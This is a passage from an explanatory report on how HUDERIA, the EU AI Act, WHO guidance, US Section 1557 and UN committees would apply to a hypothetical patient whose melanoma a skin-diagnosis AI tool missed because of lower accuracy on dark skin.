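The Council of Europe has also published a method for assessing AI systems, called HUDERIA. It is not binding, and states can use it whether or not they join the convention. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four parts, which Ruth's hospital could have carried out as follows:

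1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The hospital describes the tool and the patients it will affect, and notes any tests for bias. It looks for risk factors in the tool's purpose, design and planned use, lists the rights at stake, and decides whether to reject the tool, stop the assessment or continue.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It consults people whom the tool might harm, especially those with little influence over its design, and considers which points of view its own team lacks.
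3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It judges each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the patient's position, and only then to compensate her. It also decides who is responsible for each step and how patients can seek a remedy.

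The hospital would repeat the review whenever the tool, its use or the patients changed.

The first part might have been enough to help Ruth, because the hospital would have noticed that it had no test results for patients with dark skin. But an assessor could still underestimate the scope of the problem. HUDERIA measures a group's exposure by the proportion of its members who suffer the harm, so the result depends on whether the assessor counts all the patients or only those with the disease. Suppose the tool examines 10,000 patients with dark skin, 20 of whom have melanoma, and misses 7 of those cases. That is 0.07% of the patients examined but 35% of those with melanoma, which is the more useful figure for a diagnostic tool.

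HUDERIA gives benefits less attention than risks. In a footnote, it instructs assessors to account for positive effects too, because bias can also affect who receives them. In the first part, the hospital asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks and how much risk AI adds to existing care, which requires a baseline. But the four measures in the third part apply only to harms. The hospital could write "better access to dermatology" without counting the melanomas that nobody would otherwise have found. Assessors could easily measure the scale and scope of benefits as well.

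The Council of Europe's suggested list of concerns for healthcare includes health and equality but omits the category containing the right to science. An assessor who followed the list closely might not ask whether outsiders may publish their own tests of the tool.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and applies to foreign developers who sell their systems in the EU. Under the Act, the company that made Ruth's tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

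Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, but they do not have to record any benefits.

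Ruth's hospital is a public body, but it would not have to carry out this assessment in her case. Article 27 covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or determining who is eligible for public health services. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. A hospital may therefore have to assess the software it uses to prioritise emergency patients without having to assess the software it uses to diagnose cancer.

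In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for both kinds of system in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the American law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Article 27 assessment is postponed to the same date. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the date for medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late. Medical device law still applies in the meantime, but the AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet protect Ruth when the nurse photographed her foot.

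Article 10 is the most relevant of these rules for her, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. The amendment could weaken this duty for medical devices, because the European Commission may limit it and other duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify how. A tool could pass device law's test of benefits against risks on average and still miss a third of the melanomas in patients with dark skin. The Commission should not treat the two protections as equivalent unless device law also requires results for each group.

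### WHO's guidance

Health ministries often follow WHO's advice, although WHO cannot fine hospitals. In 2021 WHO published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, which proposed six principles, including protecting patients' autonomy, making someone accountable, and ensuring inclusiveness and equity.

The campaign group Privacy International reviewed the guidance at WHO's request. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group praised the treatment of bias and human rights, but objected that WHO had not challenged the assumption that AI makes health systems more efficient, despite little evidence for it. It wanted a human rights impact assessment of every AI application in healthcare, and bans where the concerns were too great.

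The objection was fair in 2021 and still applies to most products, although the Swedish breast-screening trial has since shown that AI can greatly reduce the amount of reading radiologists do. But the proposed remedy would test the assumption only if the assessment also measured benefits.

Privacy International is more persuasive on procurement. It has found that public bodies often buy systems they do not understand well enough to supervise, and that weak contracts leave people with few ways to seek redress. Ruth's hospital could have asked for accuracy figures by skin tone before signing the contract.

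WHO's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other data, came closer to what Ruth needed. It recommended that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after the release of any such model used on a large scale. The auditors should publish the results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. These results could show who had gained from a model as well as who had lost. But the recommendation does not bind governments, and Ruth's tool may be a simpler model that processes only photographs.

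In September 2026, WHO (2026) announced a report on the ethics review and oversight of AI-related health research, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. Ethics committees usually review a study before recruitment begins, so they can ask whether it will include enough people with dark skin to measure an AI tool's accuracy for them. They are less likely to help a patient whose hospital has bought a finished product for ordinary care.

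### Permission to look for bias

Ruth's hospital could have discovered the gap only by comparing the tool's results for patients with different skin colours. European data protection law treats data about health and racial or ethnic origin as sensitive, so hospitals may worry that such a comparison is illegal.

The Digital Omnibus reduces this obstacle. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, such as hospitals, and to providers of other AI systems. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. As Orrick explains, they must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data, and they must restrict access to any sensitive data they use and delete it in time.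 For a skin tool, an estimate of skin tone from the photographs might be enough.

Article 4a only gives permission, so it does not oblige Ruth's hospital to test anything, and a hospital that fears bad publicity may choose not to. Having to delete the data could also make it harder for a patient to prove her case years later. A hospital can avoid this by keeping the totals for each group after it deletes the individual records.

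### Whom can Ruth sue?

Ruth's strongest claims are probably under national law, because a national court can order someone to pay her. She could bring four main claims:

| Against | Claim | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Negligence | A careful hospital would not have relied on the tool in this way, and its carelessness harmed her |
| The hospital | Indirect racial discrimination | Facts suggesting that the tool puts patients with dark skin at a disadvantage |
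| The developer | Defective product | The tool was defective, and the defect harmed her |
| The state | Breach of the right to health or the ban on discrimination | The state failed to take reasonable steps against the inequality |

She should start by asking the hospital for her records, which EU data protection law entitles her to see. She needs the photograph, the tool's score and the software version. She also needs to know whether a doctor checked the result.

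Ruth's own case proves little about discrimination, since the tool also misses 10% of melanomas in patients with light skin, so she needs results for other patients. If the hospital's records show that the tool missed 7 of 20 melanomas in patients with dark skin, that is strong evidence, because a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss at least that many only about 0.2% of the time. Four misses out of 20 would be much weaker evidence, because the same tool would miss at least that many about 13% of the time. Ruth is unlikely to obtain these figures alone, so she may need help from a patients' group or a national equality body.

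The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and makes the discrimination claim easier to prove. Once Ruth establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. It could argue that the tool was a proportionate way to find more cancers. The tool's benefits would then count as part of the hospital's defence. The argument would be weak if the hospital could have sent patients with dark skin to a dermatologist at little extra cost.

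### Did the unequal accuracy cause her harm?

To get compensation for the spread of her cancer, Ruth generally has to prove that the hospital's or the developer's fault caused it. Of every 100 patients with dark skin and melanoma, the tool misses 35. If it were as sensitive for them as for everyone else, it would miss 10. Assuming that those 10 would be among the 35, an equally sensitive tool would have detected melanoma in the other 25, and the chance that Ruth is one of them is about 71%.

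That is enough where a court asks whether something is more likely than not, as English and American courts usually do in civil cases, but some European courts require greater certainty. If the tool's sensitivity for patients with dark skin were 82%, it would miss 18 of them, and equal accuracy would have saved 8 of the 18, or 44%. Each of those 18 patients could lose in court, even though the tool had certainly harmed some of them.

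Ruth must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have stopped the cancer from spreading. If there was a 60% chance of that, the combined probability is only about 43%. She might succeed more easily by claiming that the hospital failed to check the tool at all, because she could argue that a careful hospital would have sent her to a dermatologist, who would probably have recognised the melanoma.

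A new EU directive on defective products will help future patients with these problems. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the version of the tool that missed Ruth's melanoma.

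### If Ruth lived in the United States

In the United States, Ruth could rely on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race and colour in health programmes that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI systems.

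The rule forbids hospitals to discriminate through such tools. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In judging these efforts, the department can consider a hospital's size and resources, what the developer told it, and whether it has a procedure for evaluating tools.

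These two duties fit Ruth's case badly because the skin tool receives a photograph and no information about race, so the hospital could argue that it never had to identify the tool. The general ban still applies to the hospital, but it covers the developer only if the developer also receives federal money. The rule also does not require hospitals to measure a tool's benefits.

Enforcement is uncertain. Ruth could complain to the department's Office for Civil Rights within 180 days, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over such effects under the main law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and a court might apply the same limit to Section 1557. Federal administrations replaced the Section 1557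 rules in 2020 and 2024, so her lawyer would have to check which version was in force. A malpractice claim in a state court might be simpler.

### Complaining to the UN

If Ruth's claims fail in the European courts, she can complain to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights under the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty in force since 2013. Only about 30 of the Covenant's 173 parties have joined it. Her complaint must be against the state, because the Committee cannot hear a case against a hospital or company. She must normally have tried every effective remedy in her own country and must complain within a year of the last decision.

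The Committee would assess whether the state had taken reasonable steps, bearing in mind that states can choose between different policies. It would not decide whether the nurse or the software made a mistake. Ruth would therefore need evidence about the government's conduct, such as whether it had required anyone to test the tool on dark skin, or whether it had learned of the gap and done nothing. The state could reply that the tool had found hundreds of melanomas in towns without a dermatologist. This would be relevant to whether buying the tool was reasonable, but it would not explain why nobody had tested it on patients like her.

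If Ruth won, the Committee could recommend compensation and changes to the law. The state would have to consider the Committee's views and reply within six months, but they would not bind it the way a court judgment would.

The Committee can decide cases about healthcare, and it has found that Italy violated a woman's right to health during fertility treatment. But most of its work is on other subjects. At its February 2026 session it took decisions on 42 complaints, all about housing, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026). It discontinued 39 of them and decided only two on their merits.

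Ruth could instead complain to CERD, the UN committee on racial discrimination, if her state accepts its complaints procedure. About twice as many states accept this procedure as accept the other, though the United States accepts neither. CERD has warned about racial bias in medical algorithms. Ruth would have to complain within six months of the last national decision, and she could not expect both committees to examine the same case.

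### State reports and the Committee's first look at AI

Every party to the Covenant, whether or not it accepts individual complaints, must report regularly to the Committee. The Committee sends the state a list of issues, questions the government's delegation in public, and publishes conclusions and recommendations. Patients' groups can submit their own information. Ruth would get no compensation this way, but the Committee could recommend that the state test diagnostic tools on all groups of patients, which might protect more people than a judgment in her favour.

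Reporting is also the procedure best suited to recording benefits. Article 16 of the Covenant requires states to report their progress as well as the measures they have taken. A ministry could report how many melanomas doctors found before and after it introduced the tool, how many patients began treatment, and how the results differed by skin colour. The ministry has a motive to emphasise successes, so the Committee needs independent figures for comparison.

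The main weakness is delay. According to UN Geneva, 49 periodic reports were overdue in February 2026, more than 16 of them by over ten years. The Committee expected its next session to be in October but could not confirm the dates because of the UN's financial crisis. Lack of money had also stopped the Committee from introducing a simpler reporting procedure, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

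The "initial reflection" on AI took place at the same session. It created no new obligations, and the general comment the Committee was then drafting was on armed conflict. But the Committee can already use General Comments 14, 20 and 25 to question governments about medical AI. In its next list of issues for Ruth's country, it could ask what share of melanomas the health service finds in patients with dark skin, and what that share was before the hospitals bought the software.
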